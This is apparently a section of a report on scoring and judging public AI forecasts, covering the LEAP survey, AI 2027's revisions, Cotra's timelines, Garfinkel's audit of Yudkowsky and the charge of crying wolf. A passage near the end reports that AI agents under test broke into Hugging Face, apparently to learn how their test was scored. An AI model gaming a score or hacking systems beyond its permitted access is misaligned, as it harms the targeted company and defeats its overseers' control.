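Forecasts of what other experts will say can also be mistaken for forecasts of events. The 23% figure for rapid AI progress by 2030 comes from the LEAP survey that Murphy and colleagues describe. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the question asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the closest match to events. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would answer 23%. So would someone who sees a 23% chance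 of progress so rapid that the whole panel recognises it. The institute has since corrected its wording. Any overall risk calculated by treating the 23% as the probability of rapid progress, including the earlier illustration of 4% to 8%, needs caution for the same reason.

### Does short-range skill carry over?

Organisers ask short-range questions partly to learn whom to believe about the distant future. This didn't work in the 2022 tournament, where the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100.

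The test could have missed a modest relationship. Luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions, and it weakens a correlation as follows:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill).

If a third of the variation reflects skill, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as about 0.14. With 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 isn't statistically significant. The result therefore rules out a strong link but not a weak one. It also doesn't show whether accurate forecasters are better judges of long-range risk, because nobody yet knows which long-range forecasts are right.

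Data on forecasts that took decades to resolve are scarce. Philip Tetlock and three colleagues published some in 2023, on forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose topics that change slowly, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy also declined faster with time on topics where specialists had no advantage in short-range forecasts.

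This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that where expertise is useful at all, it can remain useful over 25 years. But it supports trusting specialists on their own subject, and doesn't show that a good record of forecasting elections carries over to AI. AI also changes much faster than borders do, so a specialist in today's language models may know little about the systems that matter in 2050.

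AI systems that make forecasts also show that skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another. The best of them now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. Many AI policy questions take that form.

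The next large set of results from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### Whether governments should use these probabilities

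Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write Normal Tech, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government needs a forecaster's reasoning as well as a probability. Policies such as restricting the open release of AI models burden people who may not share the government's fears. Officials owe those people an explanation, which has to come from the forecaster.

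Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to justify a forecast of AI risk. A forecaster can count how often similar events have happened. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster can also calculate the risk from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroid impacts, with the help of past observations, because an asteroid is a purely physical system. That leaves personal judgement, which may be no more than a guess. Others might still trust the judgement of a forecaster with a good record, but the 2022 tournament showed no link between forecasters' records and their views on extinction.

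They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and they don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable.

Evidence on how people answer surveys also supports Narayanan and Kapoor. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction as odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, because they were more used to probabilities or had already considered the subject. But wording can affect experts too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at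 every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some delay makes sense, because companies would need time to adopt the machines, but 69 years is hard to explain that way.

One reply is that governments can't avoid estimating the risk. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says people debating AI policy already assume the risk is large enough to matter, usually without saying how large. A government that does nothing also relies on an estimate that the risk is too small to justify acting. Stating the estimate as a number at least lets other people challenge it.

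In a report for the research organisation RAND, mostly drafted by language models and checked by researchers, Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They ask whether such a war is plausible, whether it would matter and whether anyone is ready for it.

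A decision may not depend on which forecast is right. Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction by AI. That would cut the risk by 0.038 percentage points on the superforecasters' estimate and by 0.3 points on the AI specialists'. If society would pay a given sum to avert certain extinction, the precaution is worth up to 0.038% of that sum on the first estimate and 0.3% on the second. A precaution that costs less than 0.038% of the sum is therefore worth taking on either estimate.

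| Cost, as a share of what society would pay to avert certain extinction | Worth it on the superforecasters' estimate | Worth it on the AI specialists' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1% | No | Yes |
| 1% | No | No |

Superforecasters and experts would both take the cheap precaution and reject the expensive one. This may be why they agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

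The reply is much weaker for the policies in the middle row, where the choice depends on a number that nobody can verify. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example, restricting open models, may well be one of them. A government imposing such a policy would also have to defend it on other grounds, such as smaller harms that people can already measure.

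## Disputes over how to judge public AI forecasts

People who argue about AI forecasts in public seldom use a scoring rule. They usually quote a date, compare it with events so far, and decide whether the forecaster looks foolish. Scoring the same forecasts as probabilities often narrows the gap between winner and loser, and sometimes shows that it is too early to call anyone the loser.

### AI 2027 and its most likely year

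*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate programming and then build superintelligence, all during 2027. AI destroys humanity in one ending, and people slow development in the other. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they saw no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through. The team said it aimed for accuracy and that concrete predictions would let people judge years later who had been right. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

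Many readers took the title of "AI 2027" as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecast's most likely year and its median can differ a lot.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
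| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 15% | 41% |
| 2029 | 11% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| Later or never | 40% | |

This forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year for the technology to arrive, but her median is in 2029. She gives a 74% chance that it won't exist at the end of 2027, so she expects that year to end without it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who shares the team's fears, complained that the title gained short-term attention but would lose credibility in 2027, at the expense of more cooperative people. A team member replied that they would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had objected before publication, and said he had himself argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Others defended the title, arguing that anyone who believes AI may arrive that soon should say so loudly, so that people can prepare and so that the forecaster is shown to be wrong if it doesn't.

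That is a good defence of publishing the forecast but a weaker one of the title, which gives a year without a probability. One participant in these arguments thought most people treat a 10% chance of disaster as something that either won't happen or certainly will. If so, a year on the cover makes a modest probability look like a firm prediction. But a title without a date would have given critics less to check.

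### Punishing the revision

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates that Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland have given for artificial general intelligence. The term here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. The last row subtracts a year and a half because both men then shortened their forecasts by that much, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

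| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Newspapers covered the move to later dates in 2025. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project objected that several newspapers had compared the most likely year given in 2025 with a median given later. If each year stands for its midpoint, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, but subtracting the year in the title of *AI 2027* from his new median gives three and a half.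 The same mistake makes Lifland's median appear to have moved by seven and a half years instead of three and a half. The project acknowledged that it hadn't displayed the comparable figures very prominently.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". Marcus concluded that national policy rested on a fantasy.

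2027 had not begun when these critics wrote, so the central prediction for that year could not yet have failed. They were reacting to the forecasters' announcement that they had changed their minds. A revision does show that a forecaster now thinks the old number was wrong, and readers are entitled to notice. But there would have been no headline if Kokotajlo had kept quiet about his new median, so such reactions give forecasters a reason to hide what they learn.

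In 2021 the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed a way to test whether a forecaster revises too much. If she updates correctly, the squares of all her revisions should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the question resolves, where p is her first forecast. Someone who starts at 30% should therefore expect a total of 0.21. Cutting 30% to 15% adds 0.0225 to the total, so she could make about nine moves of that size before anyone had reason to say she revises too much. The test requires her successive probabilities for one fixed event, which a list of medians doesn't provide. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests a different problem, that she keeps underreacting. Lifland's median moved earlier at every step from 2021 to April 2025.

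Other people were changing their minds at the same time. Wiblin (2026) describes how expectations of imminent AI spread through the field in early 2025 and then fell below their starting level. The two men may have been responding to the same evidence as others, or to the shift in opinion itself.

In 2026 Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast dates earlier again. Their April update cited faster growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and the sudden popularity of coding agents. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

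This time a critic, Zvi, complained that forecasters had been too slow. He wrote that many of November's updates looked like people making up for an earlier failure to update, and he worried that some were now overreacting. That last worry has some basis, because Lifland and colleagues say one METR report influenced them more than any other single factor. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI progress was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to AI. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic withheld the most important data as proprietary. On a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small speed-up in its own work.

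Incentives can also affect the evidence behind a forecast. METR, for example, takes no money from the AI companies but depends on them for access, and Anthropic offered one of the report's co-authors a job during the project. The co-author declined, and METR has since tightened its rules.

### How the forecasters graded themselves

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first nine months with events.

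| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Its lead over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The project estimated that measurable progress overall was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the transition to superintelligence lasts from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the start to the end of 2027 and the finish to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project preferred a start in mid-2028 and a finish in mid-2030.

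The 65% figure depends on how the graders weight their predictions. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project chose the first method, which gave the harsher grade, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Progress in the length of coding tasks was either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error.

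Second Thoughts includes the objection that the 65% mainly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. The scenario's defenders replied that revenue, which is closer to real usefulness, had since passed the predicted level. The worst grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project (2026) called that grade arguably too harsh. The graders had learned that AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than they had assumed, so by the end of the year the speedup had only reached the level where they had thought it started.

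The pace of events can show whether they are ahead of the scenario or behind it, but it doesn't measure how accurate a probability was. The scenario didn't attach a probability to each detail, and readers shouldn't expect every detail to come true. If 15 independent predictions each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all 15 are right is only 3.5%. Marcus made a related point in 2025 when he gave the scenario "some very small probability" of happening exactly as described. The same is true of any detailed story, and it doesn't settle how likely superintelligence is to arrive by 2027 in some other way.

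Kokotajlo also wrote an earlier scenario, published in August 2021 and running to 2026. By his team's account, it got many things wrong but foresaw American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the publication date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also helped to write *AI 2027*, so his praise isn't independent. Even so, two graded scenarios are better evidence for judging a forecaster than one title.

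### Cotra's median and the value of two bits

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning software that could raise world economic growth about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year. People usually summarise her report by its median, about 2050, and those who expected AI sooner often treat it as a notorious mistake. Her model gave a 17% chance that training would be affordable by 2036, 50% by 2053 and 78% by 2100.

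A friend of Cotra's defended her by comparing probabilities instead of medians. He guessed that she would have given artificial general intelligence a 10% chance of arriving between 2025 and 2036, while the groups with the shortest timelines might have said 40%. The logarithmic score then gives a loss for each forecast.

| Outcome | Cotra (10%) | Rival (40%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It arrives between 2025 and 2036 | 3.3 bits | 1.3 bits | Rival ahead by 2.0 |
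| It doesn't | 0.15 bits | 0.74 bits | Cotra ahead by 0.6 |

A reader who trusted the two equally at first should favor the rival by four to one if the technology arrives, and Cotra by three to two if it doesn't. The rival scores better on average if the true chance of arrival is above about 23%. A four-to-one ratio, or two bits, is a real advantage, but a forecaster could gain as much by giving 80% to an event that happens when someone else gave it 20%, so it hardly justifies treating one of them as wise and the other as foolish.

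The rival's advantage shrinks if he also expected AI even earlier. Suppose that in 2020 he gave a 40% chance that it would arrive before 2025 and a 20% chance that it would arrive between 2025 and 2036. If it arrives in 2030, he beats Cotra by only one bit, because he put most of his early probability on years that passed without it. Critics of slow forecasts tend to forget such early misses.

In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030, and Cotra's model gave a 7.7% chance that transformative AI would be affordable to train by then. If both were scored logarithmically as forecasts of the same event, Kokotajlo would finish 2.7 bits ahead of the model if it happened by 2030 and 0.9 bits behind if it didn't. The comparison is rough because people could lose control of the future before AI transforms the economy, or some time after they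 could afford to train transformative AI.

Besides the median, Cotra's report forecast billion-dollar training runs by 2025. Two years after the report, the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million, which was far too low. Cotra has since moved her timeline much earlier. She now works at METR, and Mother Jones quotes her as saying in November 2026 that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

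### Explicit numbers and hints

Yudkowsky has been one of the harshest critics of Cotra's report. He says he told her that nobody knew the date, that her premises were clearly false, and that if he had to say which way her timeline was off, he would call it too long. In his view, a forecaster can do better by saying "I don't know" than by publishing many wrong claims.

Cotra's defenders objected that this punishes people for making clear forecasts. Anyone can check a long numerical report, but a critic who publishes no number can claim credit if AI arrives early and deny having predicted anything if it doesn't. Opponents can also quote the failures that even a well-calibrated forecaster will have, which they can't do to someone who only hints at a forecast. The same incentive makes forecasters skip hard questions on platforms that rank them by their average score.

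Yudkowsky has hinted at his own timeline. In December 2022 he wrote that parents conceiving then might have "a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten, and he had already bet Bryan Caplan on whether the world would end by 2030. Another of Cotra's defenders combined remarks like these into a median of about 2029 and asked whether Yudkowsky would accept the label "doctrine of AGI in 2029". The defender compared Cotra's median with the life expectancy of a 52-year-old American woman in 1990 to show what is wrong with such labels. Half of these women would live past 2020 and about 5% would die by 2005, but nobody would call that a prediction of death in 2020.

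It is fair to infer a number this way and invite the person to correct it, because this puts both sides on the same scale. Arguments are shorter when both sides have given numbers. Before AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% and Paul Christiano had put it at 8%, so Yudkowsky scores one bit better on a logarithmic scale. Both did much better than the tournament's superforecasters.

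An explicit probability can also be useless if it has no deadline. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%. If he had set a deadline and humanity survived it, he would lose 13 bits under a logarithmic scoring rule, but without a deadline he can never lose. The same article quotes Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, as saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". His comparison also has no deadline, and it gives no probability for nuclear war.

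Besides calling the 2050 median inaccurate, Yudkowsky believes that Open Philanthropy used it to decide what to fund and promoted it at the expense of better forecasts. People familiar with the organisation dispute this. One recalled that it aimed most of its AI safety money at scenarios with shorter timelines or higher risk. Scoring the forecast can't settle this dispute, because a forecast's accuracy doesn't show whether an institution acted on it well or hedged sensibly in case it was wrong.

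### Garfinkel's audit of Yudkowsky

In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel examined Eliezer Yudkowsky's record of predictions. Many people gave special weight to Yudkowsky's view that AI would almost certainly kill everyone, because he had thought about the danger for a long time and had developed many of the original arguments. In response, Garfinkel listed dramatic and apparently overconfident claims that Yudkowsky had made at different stages of his career. As a young man, for instance, Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers.

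Readers asked how Garfinkel had chosen his examples. He had originally called them cherry-picked, and he later explained that they were the ones that came to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists. He regretted not describing this process at the start. He also said he might remove one example, and that he should have either defended his conclusion about deference more fully or presented the list only as some evidence.

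A list of failed predictions is weak evidence of overconfidence when the reader doesn't know how many predictions it came from. Suppose someone makes 40 independent predictions, each with 80% confidence. If she is perfectly calibrated, a critic still has a 97% chance of finding at least four failures. If only 60% of such predictions come true, he is almost certain to find four. Finding four failures therefore favours overconfidence over perfect calibration by only 1.03 to 1. If he instead counts all 40 predictions and reports 16 failures, the evidence favours a true rate of 60% over 80% by about 66 to 1.

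Garfinkel's best answer is that his examples were unusual mistakes. Few people conclude in their early twenties that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then build a career on preventing it. The old claim also closely resembles the current one. If most people have no such episode, finding one is informative even without a full count, though it is still a single episode from long ago.

Other critics thought early concern deserved more credit. They argued that anyone who develops new ideas will have a mixed record, and that people with spotless records have mostly avoided making large claims. They pointed out that Yudkowsky's community had moved strongly towards his views over the previous decade. In their view, readers need such a thinker to help them decide which ideas to take seriously more than they need precise probabilities.

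Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was original but denied that this made his probabilities reliable. Someone can adopt a view early because she understood the evidence first or because she is too easily convinced, and both kinds of people will sometimes be right. Reliable probabilities matter for decisions because a 5% risk and a 99% risk call for different policies. The community's change of mind is also weaker evidence than a resolved question, because Yudkowsky helped to cause it. A forecaster scored against next year's consensus could similarly campaign to change that consensus.

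### The charge of crying wolf

Critics of AI warnings often compare the people who give them to the boy who cried wolf. The comparison depends on three assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence: that these people predicted disasters that didn't happen, that listeners now discount their warnings, and that the absence of a disaster shows the warnings were wrong.

Very few well-known people seem to have predicted that AI would cause a catastrophe by a date that has now passed. Around the end of 2024, one defender of the warnings looked for such predictions and asked the public to send examples, but found none that she judged both specific and already refuted. Critics had mostly quoted calls for regulation, which don't imply that disaster is certain without it. Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 prediction that AI would surpass humans within 5 to 20 years can't be refuted before 2043. Her search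 was limited because her followers mostly shared her views, and she did find one fringe protest group that had reportedly treated existing models as an extinction risk. Yudkowsky's old fear of nanotechnology is a better example of a prediction that failed by its date, though it wasn't about AI.

This defence is only partly reassuring, because a forecaster who avoids near deadlines can't be proved wrong early. The defender did set a deadline, writing that if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't appeared within ten years at most, it would be fair to say that her side had cried wolf.

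Weather researchers have found mixed evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. But for a 2019 paper, Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether residents took shelter. Residents also had little idea what that rate was.

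LeClerc and Joslyn tested the effect of false alarms in a 2015 experiment in which participants decided whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Participants were less willing to follow advice that had produced many false alarms, but slightly reducing the false alarms made no significant difference. Showing participants the probability of freezing improved both their trust in the advice and their decisions.

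There is reason to expect the same with AI. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be well calibrated or an alarmist. If the forecaster gives a disaster a 10% chance, and only 1% of such warnings from alarmists come true, a quiet outcome should lower the reader's trust only from 50% to 48%. Now suppose she takes the warning to mean a 90% chance, and expects only 10% of alarmists' warnings at that level to come true. The same quiet outcome should then lower her trust from 50% to 10%. Much of the loss of trust therefore depends on what probability readers think the forecaster gave. Tornado warnings are also frequent and local, so people can learn from survivors nearby, whereas human extinction would leave no survivors to learn from.

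### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Before 2000, many computers stored years as two digits, and programmers feared widespread failures when the date changed. They worked on the problem for years, and when little went wrong, many people decided the danger had been imaginary.

A forecaster whose warning may prompt precautions can protect her record by publishing conditional forecasts. She might put the risk at 10% if governments do nothing and 2% if they take certain precautions. If governments take the precautions and no disaster follows, only the 2% forecast applies, and the outcome neither counts against the 10% forecast nor confirms it. To claim that her warning prevented a disaster, she needs separate evidence, such as a comparison with places that took fewer precautions.

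Her overall forecast has to allow for its own influence. Suppose that if she publishes a probability of q, the chance that governments act is 5q. If she says 10%, they act half the time, and the real risk falls to 6%. The forecast that remains correct after publication has to satisfy

q = 0.10 − 5q × (0.10 − 0.02),

which gives about 7.1%. In practice nobody knows how strongly governments respond, which is a good reason to publish the two conditional numbers.

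A precaution can also be right even if the disaster would never have happened. If it cuts the risk from 10% to 2%, it is worth taking whenever it costs less than 8% of the harm the disaster would do. Someone who correctly gives ten independent threats a 10% chance each should expect nine of them not to happen, and there is a 35% chance that none will. She would look wrong nearly every time if judged by outcomes, even though her probabilities and precautions were sound.

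A worthwhile precaution doesn't justify a wrong probability. If the evidence supported 10% and a forecaster said 90%, she was overconfident, even if the precaution was worth taking at 10%. In that case, "better safe than sorry" is an excuse Philip Tetlock heard from experts who said they had made the right mistake. If the evidence supported one chance in a million, 10% would still be a bad forecast even if the disaster happened.

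### Were the pessimists refuted?

The later dates showed at most that two forecasters had moved their medians back by a few years, but in late 2025 Krishnan treated the change as proof that the warnings had misled the government. Later grading supported the complaint that the scenario had run too fast, but it didn't assess whether advanced AI would be dangerous.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), Marcus argues that people who warned of imminent superintelligence wanted to slow AI down but sped it up instead. Their warnings, he writes, gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the US government that it couldn't do without the technology. He partly blames this for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's clash with Anthropic, which had resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and for drones without human control. He also fears that nobody will listen when truly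 general AI does arrive.

His charge combines a claim about accuracy with a claim about effects, and either could be true without the other. An accurate warning can start a race, which makes the warning partly self-fulfilling, the reverse of what happened with the computer date problem. The evidence for this effect is thin, because nobody can observe how much money companies would have raised, or how much governments would have cared, without the warnings. The companies also had their own reasons to promote short timelines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 to expect AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

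In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Mother Jones treats the attack as a prominent example of models prioritising a good score over what their designers wanted. Anyone who had said such behaviour happened only in fiction was wrong. But the attack killed nobody, and it provides little evidence about whether the chance of human extinction is 1% or 50%.

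In the summer of 2025, Marcus wrote that he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models truly acted without human intervention. A year later hundreds of agents attacked a company, which makes that view hard to maintain. He also saw no evidence that AI could outcompete scientists except in menial work, whereas Mother Jones now describes the best models as superhuman at mathematics. But he had also warned that governments and companies were relying on systems they couldn't control, and the attack fits that warning. The attack isn't evidence for or against his claim that warnings about AI sped up its development.

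### Reassurances with a deadline

Confident reassurance can be justified when well-tested theory supports it. Physicists could cite such theory in 2008, when a lawsuit claimed that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Reassurances about AI have no comparable theory behind them, so they need a stated probability and time frame as much as warnings about AI do.

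The blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecasts that by the end of 2027 nothing "particularly scary" will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". Its writer had pictured himself gloating at Christmas 2027 about how wrong *AI 2027* had been, then realised that this wouldn't count unless he registered a prediction. He deserves credit for committing himself, but both phrases are vague enough that he could deny being wrong. The Hugging Face attack frightened many people, and he could still say that it wasn't scary enough. On self-improvement, METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up its own development, while OpenAI's findings suggest that the effect is small.

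In his post about the postponed scenario, Marcus also offers a bolder reassurance that artificial general intelligence is "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term". Several public forecasts on both sides now have deadlines within a few years.

| Forecast | Deadline | What a scorer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 | A probability |
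| Christiano: a "reasonable chance" of a disaster killing very large numbers, or of the government's overthrow | May 2027 | A number for "reasonable" |
| Lifland and colleagues: a superhuman AI researcher, unless development slows | End of 2027 | A test that outsiders can run |
| *My AI Predictions for 2027*: nothing particularly scary | End of 2027 | A definition of "scary" |
| Marcus: no artificial general intelligence | January 2029 | A probability and an agreed definition |

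If Marcus's flat denial is read as a 1% chance, and a rival gives 50% for the same event and deadline, the rival loses one bit under a logarithmic score whatever happens. Marcus loses 6.6 bits if the event happens and almost nothing if it doesn't. He therefore scores better on average only if the true chance is below about 15%.
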